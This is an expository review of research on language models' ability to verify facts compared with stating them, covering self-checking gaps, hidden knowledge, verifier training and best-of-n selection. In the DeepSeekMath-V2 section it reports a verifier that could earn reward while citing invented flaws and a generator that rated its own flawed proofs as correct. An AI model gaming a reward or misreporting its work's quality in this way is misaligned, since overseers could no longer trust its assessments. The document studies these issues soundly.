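A model that reads evidence while judging has an advantage over one that answers from memory. That advantage explains much of an early result in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023). Four models completed sentences and wrote five-sentence paragraphs about subjects on Wikipedia, without any documents to consult. Human annotators checked the text against Wikipedia.

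FLAN-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, was the least factual of the four models. Annotators found 33 percent of its completed sentences factual, compared with 90 percent for GPT-3.5. None of FLAN-T5's paragraphs was factual throughout, and even for GPT-3.5 only 23 percent were.

Guan and colleagues then used FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT as verifiers and gave them ten retrieved Wikipedia passages with each statement. FLAN-T5 performed best overall. On sentences from the generated paragraphs, the published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 8 percent of those that annotators had not judged factual, compared with about 32 percent for ChatGPT and about 57 percent for GPT-3.5.

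The next table shows how much these verifiers relied on evidence. It gives their accuracy on FEVER, a set of short claims based on Wikipedia, about half of which are true.

| Evidence supplied with the claim | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| The passage that settles the claim | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Ten random passages | 64.8% | 61.5% |
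| One misleading sentence | 9.4% | 24.0% |

Without evidence, ChatGPT judged claims better than FLAN-T5 by nearly 8 points. FLAN-T5 caught up only when it was given text, and slightly overtook ChatGPT when that text mixed relevant and irrelevant passages. Guan and colleagues suggest that training on noisy inputs may have taught FLAN-T5 to ignore irrelevant material. When the models were given a misleading sentence that contradicted a true claim or restated a false one, their verdicts mostly followed it.

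The experiment shows that a model with little reliable knowledge of its own can compare a claim with a document, but not that FLAN-T5 stored facts that it failed to state. Testing that would require giving the model the same passages for both writing and judging, or no passages for either.

### False claims that models recognise later

In another early experiment, models judged their own claims without outside evidence. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities.

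Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterward. ChatGPT was right 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 17 percent. When they were wrong, they supported the answer with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent.

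The models could identify many falsehoods they had just written. Zhang and colleagues attribute the falsehoods to the order in which the models write. A model can't test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces its first word, so it guesses and then writes an explanation that fits the guess. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10 percent on primes and 30 percent on flights.

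The recognition rates aren't a general measure of judgment, because every claim in the second session was false and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The second task was also easier than the first, since checking whether 13 divides a number takes one division, while showing that the number is prime takes many. For two of the three sets, the result therefore concerns calculation more than memory. Davidson and colleagues call such gaps computational and distinguish them from factual gaps, which depend on what the training data contained.

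### Findings of little or no gap

A direct way to measure the practical value of self-checking is to have a model answer a question many times, keep the answers it approves of, and see whether accuracy rises. Yuda Song and colleagues did this in *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 conference paper. According to Davidson and colleagues, Song's team found no such rise for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google.

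Some algebra shows what this test requires. Let $g$ be the share of the model's own answers that are right, $a$ the share of these that it accepts, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

$$\frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

This is higher than $g$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$, that is, if the model accepts its own right answers more often than its own wrong ones. With the basketball figures ($g$ = 0.5, $a$ = 0.80, $b$ = 0.12), filtering would raise accuracy from 50 to 87 percent. But that value of $b$ comes from scores that the researchers altered. If the model accepted 60 percent of its own wrong scores, accuracy would rise only to 57 percent, and at 80 percent it wouldn't rise at all.

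A model has trouble rejecting its own errors because they are answers it already considered likely. Its judgments can therefore be good when a researcher supplies the wrong answers but useless when the model produced them. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a model's answers, so their results and the Natural Questions finding can both be correct.

Another proposed explanation is that Qwen-2 had seen the relevant facts often enough for the gap between checking and stating them to close. This is plausible for questions the model answers reliably, but it doesn't explain the questions it still gets wrong. For those, the model either has no useful information or can't use what it has to separate its wrong answers from the right one.

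Other studies have found that models judge poorly. In 2024, Peter West and colleagues described a "generative AI paradox", in which models produce work that they can't reliably assess. Davidson and colleagues reply that those tasks differ from recalling facts, so the two results need not conflict. Also in 2024, Dongwei Jiang and colleagues had models choose among several of their own answers, and found that the models weren't reliably better at choosing than at answering.

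The choice of formula can also create a gap. When a model checks its own answers, Davidson and colleagues calculate the gap as the accuracy of its judgments minus the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of answers right and rejects every answer. Its judgments are 90 percent accurate, so the gap is 80 points, yet the checks can't improve any answer because nothing passes. Their other score corrects for fixed verdicts, and the same correction would remove this problem.

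### Chance and the habit of saying yes

A blind guess is right half the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and almost never on an open question, so raw scores favour judging. Partial knowledge widens the gap. A model that knows only the season of Ada Moss's birthday could tell the correct date from random wrong ones with a balanced accuracy of about 88 percent, but would state the date correctly only 1 percent of the time. A large gap in raw scores therefore doesn't mean the model has stored the answer.

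A simple adjustment for guessing is to subtract the percentage of wrong answers that a model accepts from the percentage of right answers that it accepts. A perfect judge scores 100, and a judge that guesses or always says yes scores about 0. If a model knew 40 percent of the facts in a test and guessed about the rest, it would state about 40 percent of them correctly and have an adjusted judging score of 40.

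The table applies this adjustment to averages that Davidson and colleagues published for six commercial models. The questions covered closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models ran with low reasoning effort and were given no evidence.

| Model | States the fact | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Adjusted judging score |
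|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34 |

Davidson and colleagues report gaps of 18 to 39 points between how well these models judge facts and how well they state them, using balanced accuracy without correcting for chance. After that correction, five of the six models judge facts about as well as they state them. Their averages are close to what we would expect if each model knew some facts and guessed about the others.

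An average can still hide a gap for particular facts. Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither state nor judge an event when little had been written about it, could judge it when there was more coverage, and could do both when there was more still. The basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle range of coverage. GPT-5.4 has an adjusted judging score of 68 on them and states 50 percent of the game scores, but 50 games are too few to establish a difference of that size. The adjustment wouldn't remove the gap for the invented facts, since the models judged those better than chance when they could state almost none.

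Five of the six models accepted right answers at least 14 percentage points more often than they rejected wrong ones, though GPT-5.4 nano's rates were much lower than the other four's. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did both at about the same rate. More reasoning widened this gap in OpenAI's models. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of right answers it accepted from 71 to 91 percent, but reduced the share of wrong answers it rejected from 54 to 43 percent. The share of facts it stated correctly barely changed.

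Caution in answering didn't carry over to judging either. GPT-5.4 nano declined most open questions on the less-covered subjects, which was appropriate because it got none of them right, but it never declined to judge a proposed answer. Its judgments were worse than chance. A habit of saying yes can't explain this, because always saying yes would give an adjusted score of 0.

A second model isn't an independent check. On stock index values, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 each made few mistakes, but both wrongly rejected the same correct value 2.3 times as often as expected by chance, and both accepted the same wrong value 3.3 times as often. The wrong values differed from the correct ones by at most 2 percent, so the models may have shared some of these mistakes because those values were the hardest to tell apart.

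Stating an answer also requires writing it out, and a model can make mistakes doing this even when it has all the information it needs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated this source of error by giving models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or wrote out all the words that fit. They needed no outside knowledge, since the list and the rule were both in the prompt.

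Four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters were better at judging whether words fit than at listing the words that did. On F1, which combines the share of listed words that fit with the share of fitting words that the model listed, the smallest model scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. When GPT-5.1 could reason before it answered, its gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap came from the difficulty of producing a whole set in one pass. A short factual answer is less demanding, but the experiment shows that a gap can arise even when a model has the same knowledge for both tasks.

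### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

Self-checking can catch factual errors only if a model sometimes holds facts that it fails to state. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such facts in *Inside-Out*, a 2025 study of what they call hidden knowledge. They measured how often right answers ranked above wrong ones, scoring the answers first by the model's output probabilities and then with a small classifier that used its internal state. Measured knowledge was on average 40 percent higher, in relative terms, with the classifier than with the output probabilities. For some questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

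The classifier was itself a small verifier, because it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The result suggests that training with a verifier objective can bring out information that a network learned from next-token prediction but doesn't use when generating text. It also implies a limit for systems that sample many answers and select the best, because a verifier can't select an answer that the model never generates.

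A model's output probabilities may also contain the right answer when its text doesn't. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short factual questions. At the first token of each answer, they added up the probabilities of every token that begins an accepted spelling of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 20 percent.

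In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model's probability for this answer was split among the first tokens "Saint" (0.24), "St" (0.12) and "C" (0.13), which begins another of the cathedral's names. The most likely token was "Mos" (0.31), the start of "Moscow". A system that always picks the most likely token would therefore write a wrong answer, even though the right one had more probability in total (0.49).

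Among nine models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, commitment failures made up 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers, and the share rose with size in both model families. These figures overstate how often the models knew the answer, because in about 80 percent of the failures only the first token matched the right answer. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the shared first name is very little evidence that the model knew the answer. The right answer had a substantial probability and the first token matched none of its accepted spellings in only 3 to 10 percent of all wrong answers.

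Even in a clear failure of this kind, the model may be uncertain, with only partial information about the answer rather than a fact it is failing to use. Yeom and colleagues found that the combined probability was well calibrated, and a well-calibrated model that gives the right answer a 30 percent chance should usually be wrong.

When post-trained models began a wrong answer in this way, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen family. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 0.30. Post-training seems to make large models put more probability on one answer, whether or not it is right, so next-token training alone doesn't explain these confident errors.

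Asking about the underlying facts separately is a more direct test. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks which scientist is meant. A simple version would ask whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. They also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. The models had no web search.

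| Model | Wrong choices | Both separate questions right | Wrong choices among those | Share of all wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55% |

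In the eight configurations Hu and colleagues tested, 36 to 80 percent of wrong choices came after the model had answered both separate questions correctly. This share partly reflects how much a model knows. Gemini answered both questions correctly in 97 percent of cases, so most of its few errors had to be among those cases. The error rate within those cases better measures how often a model fails to use what it can recall, and it ranged from 2 to 34 percent across configurations.

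In the main task, models choose between two named people, so random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that models can judge poorly even when they are given the candidates, but it provides little evidence about free recall. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 slightly, but it didn't help Gemini. Gemini had also helped write the questions, which may have affected its scores.

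Hu and colleagues argue that common associations in the training data override the decisive fact. Their behavioural results fit this idea, but they couldn't inspect the training data. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

Supplying both scientists' profiles with the question cut the error rate to between 0 and 3.4 percent. Evidence helped just as much in detecting errors afterward. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often each ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Methods based on the model's own uncertainty scored 53 to 58 percent, and those based on its internal state scored 57 to 66 percent. MiniCheck, the small verifier trained on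 artificial errors, scored 99 percent when it could compare both profiles.

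## What learning to verify does to generation

The same model can both answer questions and judge answers, so training it for one task may change how well it does the other. Researchers have tested this by rewarding a model only for its judgments and then measuring how well it answers questions. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen.

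### Training a model only to judge

The most direct test is *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. The researchers trained two copies of each of three post-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the same set of about 17,000 maths problems. Each copy received 1,000 steps of GRPO. One copy of each model earned a reward when its final answer matched the answer key. The other earned a reward only when it correctly judged whether one of its own answers was right.

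The judging copy needed new examples throughout training. It answered each problem in a batch eight times, and a program labelled the answers using an answer key. The researchers dropped malformed answers and any problem the model got wrong every time. They then kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The table gives averages over six maths tests, with 16 attempts at each question.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per solution, trained to solve | Tokens per solution, trained to judge |
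|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The copies trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and their solutions were shorter. Results on individual tests varied more. The 7B copy trained to judge was 3.8 points ahead on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, but 6.4 points behind on the 2025 AIME, a contest for American high-school students.

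The researchers conclude that learning to verify improves generation. But this comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it can't show how much either kind of training helped. A smaller test with the 1.5B model, which takes a majority vote over several answers, does include the untrained version. Across four sets of problems, the judging copy beat the untrained model by an average of about 2 points and the solving copy beat it by only 0.3, so for this model, matching ordinary training would have meant little improvement.

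The developer's own figures, in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), are another reason for caution. Before this training, the models scored 55.2, 65.9 and 75.5 percent on the full MATH set. Afterward, the copies trained to judge scored 54.6, 65.6 and 74.7 percent on MATH500, and the copies trained to solve scored lower. Because the prompts and sampling differed, the comparison doesn't show that training did harm, but it gives no sign of a large gain either.

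Combining the two kinds of training by alternating between them worked slightly better, and the three models averaged 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent. Earlier methods, such as those in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* and in *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), train both abilities at the same time. In the researchers' version of the first of these methods, the models averaged 21.1, 28.5 and 37.2 percent.

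### Whether better solvers become better judges

The same study reports that training a model to solve problems does not make it a better judge. The researchers also had each copy judge solutions written by another model, not just its own. Training to judge raised judging accuracy by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training to solve changed it by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. The claim therefore holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model gained almost as much from solving as from judging.

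The effect may depend on whether the judge reads only the final answer or the full chain of thought. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares models after reinforcement learning on different subjects. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging a final answer alone, but tended to be worse at judging a full chain of thought (correlation −0.53). On maths and coding, though, judges were consistently more accurate when they could read the reasoning.

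### Training a generator to revise

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, put a verifier into the generator's training. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution unaided often can when it sees a correct solution to compare. Wu and Raghunathan therefore used one model, Qwen3-8B, as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the reference solution and the student doesn't, and training moves the student's feedback towards the teacher's:

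$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempted solution and $y^\star$ the reference. $V_\theta$ and $V^\star$ are the student's and teacher's distributions over possible feedback, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The last term rewards correct verdicts, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

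In one test problem, a sequence starts 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The generator assumed that the sequence settles at the average of the starting terms and answered 1,010. The right answer is 1,347, because later starting terms have more weight. The untrained verifier accepted the solution, but the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption.

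Wu and Raghunathan then trained a generator with this verifier, which they kept fixed. They started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator writes a solution, then revises it over several rounds of comments from the verifier. The reward depends only on whether the last solution has the right answer, so it doesn't directly reward a better first attempt.

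First attempts improved even with no verifier at test time. On problems the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 tries, the share of correct first attempts rose from 10.7 to 14.7 percent. On problems it had solved less than a fifth of the time, the share rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent. Each set had about 150 problems. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no gain, but it probably used less computing, since a step with several rounds of revision normally takes more.

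In this experiment, unlike the previous one, the generator received no reward for judging, so its gains came from revising its work in response to criticism.

### A check on the verifier

A verifier can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In another of Wu and Raghunathan's examples, about a watch that runs slow, the trained verifier rejects a wrong answer on the grounds that it used an incorrect elapsed time of 140 hours, but then gives the correct elapsed time as 140 hours.

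*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes and judges mathematical proofs, with a built-in check against such faults. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The verifier was trained to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score. Because this reward depended only on the score, a verifier could get the full reward while citing flaws that don't exist.

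The researchers therefore had experts rate the analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those ratings. It checks whether the cited flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by an invented flaw gets a smaller reward. With this check, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those ratings, so they aren't an independent measure.

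Training alternates between the two roles. The generator starts from the verifier's weights and writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. If the reply has the right format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. A fatally flawed proof that the generator rates as perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Before the researchers added this second term, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

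With a lot of computing per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results show that one model can learn both roles very well. Shao and colleagues report no matching generator that started from other weights, so we can't tell how much learning to judge helped the model write proofs.

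Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar check when training their own verifier and found little effect. They used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier and trained a much smaller model, so their result is only weak evidence against the method.

### What explains the improvement

Judging a maths answer may largely be practice at solving the problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* formally describes a task in which the model sees a problem and a proposed answer, but not the reasoning that led to it. To judge whether "42" is right, the model has to work out the answer and compare. Rewarding correct verdicts would then also reward correct solving, though less reliably, because a guessed verdict is right half the time.

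Another possibility is that the model learns from seeing errors. The researchers took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, inserted mistakes and asked models to continue. The copy trained to judge recovered far more often than the untrained model, while the copy trained to solve recovered only slightly more often. Training to judge therefore seems to teach a model to notice mistakes, but the test doesn't show that this skill produced the scores on ordinary problems.

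Two further controls, which the study does not report, would help to separate these explanations. In the first, the model would give its verdict without writing out any reasoning, so it would still see labelled errors but get little practice at solving problems. In the second, the labels would be random, so any remaining gain would have to come from something other than learning which answers are right.

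Wu and Raghunathan's controls are more informative about their own method. The table averages first attempts over their two sets of problems.

| Further training | Correct first attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7% |
| Revising with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% |
| Revising with the generator's own feedback | 29.8% |
| Completing the second half of a reference solution | 29.1% |

The trained verifier accounts for little of the improvement in first attempts. The gain was 7.5 points with the verifier, 6.1 when the generator criticised its own work, and 5.4 when it completed half-written solutions, which involves no criticism.

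The most likely explanation is that the model gets more training signal from hard problems. A model learns nothing from a problem that it always fails, but some attempts succeed when it can revise its answer or is given half of a correct solution. This would explain why such different methods had similar effects, although the half-written solutions also gave the generator correct text to learn from.

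### From mathematics to recalled facts

No published experiment appears to have trained a model only to judge recalled facts and then measured whether it states facts more accurately. The results in mathematics are a poor guide, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as Ada Moss's birthday.

The training procedure would also exclude most facts of this kind. The maths study dropped every problem that the model got wrong in all eight attempts. A model guessing an unknown birthday at random would be wrong all eight times about 98 percent of the time, so nearly all such questions would be dropped. The remaining questions would mostly cover facts that the model already states some of the time. Training it to judge answers might make it state those facts more reliably, but this is untested.

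The closest evidence is from an older experiment on making models agree with themselves. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) noted that ChatGPT could answer "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then label "7+8=15" false. They had Alpaca-30B produce answers and judge them, kept only the cases in which answer and judgment agreed, and fine-tuned the model on those answers and judgments. The method used no correctness labels. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on all the cases.

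One of the six tasks was answering trivia questions from memory. The model wrote one answer meant to be right and one meant to mislead, and then had to pick the right one.

| Trivia questions | Untrained | All cases | Only cases that agreed, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and judgment agree | 79.9% | 74.8% | 96.4% |
| Judgments correct | 65.4% | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Answers correct | 66.3% | 68.4% | 67.5% |

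The model's answers and judgments came to agree almost every time, but its answers improved by only 1.2 points, less than in the control. Training had mostly made the model more consistent, which it can be even when its answers are wrong. On arithmetic, where the model could calculate the answer, the share of correct answers rose from 66.8 to 72.7 percent, compared with 69.1 percent in the control. The experiment trained answering and judging together, so it can't isolate the effect of judging.

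Wu and Raghunathan also tested their verifier on questions from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Qwen3-8B answered 1.5 percent of the hardest questions correctly without a verifier and 21.0 percent after revising with the trained verifier. The test measured revised answers, not first attempts, and didn't separate recall from reasoning. The verifier had also learned from reference solutions, so it may have acquired facts that the generator lacked.

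## Selecting and correcting answers with a verifier

Developers can also apply a verifier to the generator's answers without training the generator further. The verifier can pick one of several answers, block an answer, or send it back for revision. These methods work only if the verifier can detect errors to which the generator assigned a high probability.

### Three procedures

In best-of-n, the generator writes n answers to the same question, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Cobbe and colleagues used this method with 100 solutions per maths problem.

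A system can use a verifier to decide when to abstain, giving an answer only if its score is above a threshold. This is easy to combine with choosing the best of several answers. *Critique to Verify* (2025), for example, describes a verifier for maths problems that picks the best of several solutions and can also decline if none scores above the threshold.

Check-then-revise methods change the text of the answer. The best-known version is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model writes a draft, such as a short biography of Ada Moss. It then writes questions that test the claims in the draft ("Where was Ada Moss born?"), answers them, and rewrites the draft to fit the answers. In one variant, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes.

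### What selection can gain

Selection can't help if every candidate is wrong. If each answer independently has probability $g$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is right is

$$1-(1-g)^n$$

If a generator guesses Moss's birthday uniformly from 365 dates, $g$ is 1/365, and 100 attempts include the right date 24 percent of the time. No verifier can exceed that rate by selecting from those attempts. If the generator has learned a misprinted date and repeats it in every attempt, $g$ is 0 and extra attempts don't help.

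Real verifiers fall short of this limit. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out by how much in a simple case. Let $G$ be an answer's true quality and $P$ the verifier's score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is noise that is independent of the score. Choosing the answer with the highest $P$ says nothing about its $Z$, which still averages 0. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

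$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_n)]$$

A perfect verifier has $\rho = 1$, so the expected gain from an imperfect one is $\rho$ times the gain from a perfect one.

Suppose that, on average, 70 percent of the claims in a generator's biographies of one person are correct, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across biographies. The table shows the expected share of correct claims in the chosen biography.

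| Biographies written | Perfect verifier | Verifier with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 78% | 74% |
| 16 | 84% | 77% |
| 64 | 89% | 79% |

The weaker verifier needs about 32 biographies to do as well as the perfect one does with 4. These figures assume that the biographies are independent draws, that quality and score are normally distributed, and that their correlation is the same for good and bad biographies.

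A correlation of 0.5 between a verifier's scores and the correctness of answers is realistic. *UniScale* (2026) reports 0.51 across 105,840 answers. But those answers came from 210 questions and many system settings, so some of the correlation may come from the verifier giving higher scores on easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Reddy and Karmakar found that the rule predicted results poorly outside the normal model. In a program-writing test, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 32 percent of a perfect verifier's result with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 74 percent with 32 candidates. Part of the mismatch may come from their measure, which divides the final quality reached with the tested verifier by that reached with a perfect one. This ratio includes quality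 that was there before selection, whereas $\rho$ applies only to the gain. Correlation is also an average over all answers, while best-of-n depends on how well the verifier ranks the top few. A version of the rule based on rankings predicted the language models' results with a median error of about 4 percent.

More candidates can make the result worse. In a smaller test, Reddy and Karmakar's verifier judged short programs by surface features, such as which operations they contained, without running them. The programs it chose got better up to about 512 candidates and then got worse. With 2,048 candidates, they gave the right output for 10 percent of the test inputs, compared with 83 percent for programs chosen by a verifier that ran each candidate. A large enough pool contains bad programs that happen to have the features the verifier rates highly.

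### Yes-or-no verdicts and thresholds

Short factual answers are right or wrong, so the normal model fits them poorly. Suppose 30 percent of a generator's answers to a question are right, and a verifier accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The system picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all of them if the verifier accepts none. With 4 answers, the system is right 55 percent of the time. With 16, it is right 63 percent of the time, and more answers would add almost nothing because only about 63 percent of accepted answers are right. With a perfect verifier, the system would be right 76 percent of the time with 4 answers and over 99 percent of the time with 16.

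To go beyond 63 percent, the verifier has to reject more wrong answers or accept more right ones. *T1* (2025) includes a proof that, for a generator that is right half the time, rejecting more wrong answers always raises the success rate when there are two or more candidates. Finer scores also help, because they break ties between accepted answers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), finer scores, repeated judging and separate criteria all improved best-of-n selection, although the tasks involved using tools and running code rather than recalling facts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, which is rarely available.

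Best-of-n also makes a threshold less effective. Suppose a verifier has an independent 5 percent chance of passing each wrong answer. If the generator doesn't know Moss's birthday and writes one wrong date, the system states it 5 percent of the time. If it writes 16 different wrong dates, the chance that at least one passes is 56 percent, and with 100 it is 99 percent. A threshold that works for single answers will therefore be too lenient for best-of-n, so a developer who combines the two methods has to set the threshold using answers that best-of-n has already selected.

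### Which errors get past a verifier

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how acceptance and rejection rates vary with the question, the generator and the verifier. They used 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o each answered every problem 64 times. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all 15 without access to reference answers.

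Errors from stronger generators were harder to catch. On maths problems, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The share of right answers it accepted changed much less.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then counted an odd sum as even, and Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, but its argument was otherwise consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had calculated the correct probability when checking Llama's. Weak generators often contradict themselves, so a verifier can reject their answers without having the right one, but it can't catch a single wrong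 date in a well-written biography this way.

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers accepted correct answers. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on hard problems they reject correct answers that differ from their own incorrect ones. In one case, GPT-4o rejected the correct answer to a probability problem, 1/3, because it had calculated 1/5.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers, but the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problems. It was nearly linear on medium problems. On hard problems, better solvers were barely better judges. On easy problems, verifiers that solved nearly everything still differed widely in how well they caught errors.

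The knowledge tasks were 1,196 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with up to ten answer options each. The same patterns appeared there:

- On hard questions, which the 15 models answered correctly 10 to 30 percent of the time on average, judging accuracy stayed almost flat as the verifier's own ability rose.
- On medium questions, with an average of 40 to 50 percent, the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9.
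- When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the gap in accuracy between weaker and stronger generators typically shrank by 40 to 50 percent. Across all three subjects, most pairs of generators saw a reduction of over 30 percent.

These questions are only a rough guide to factual errors in free text, because many require reasoning and all of them list the right answer as an option. Zhou and colleagues used the unfiltered answers whenever the verifier rejected all of them, so their accuracy figures don't show what a system could gain by abstaining.

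Filtering answers with a verifier helped weak and medium generators most. In one group of 181 maths problems, it cut Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 to 2.5 points. Even GPT-4o added little as a verifier for strong generators. Verifiers are therefore least effective on the errors that remain after a generator improves.

### Combining weak verifiers

Several mediocre verifiers may do better together than any one of them alone if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combined 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the models had a scoring head and others gave written verdicts.

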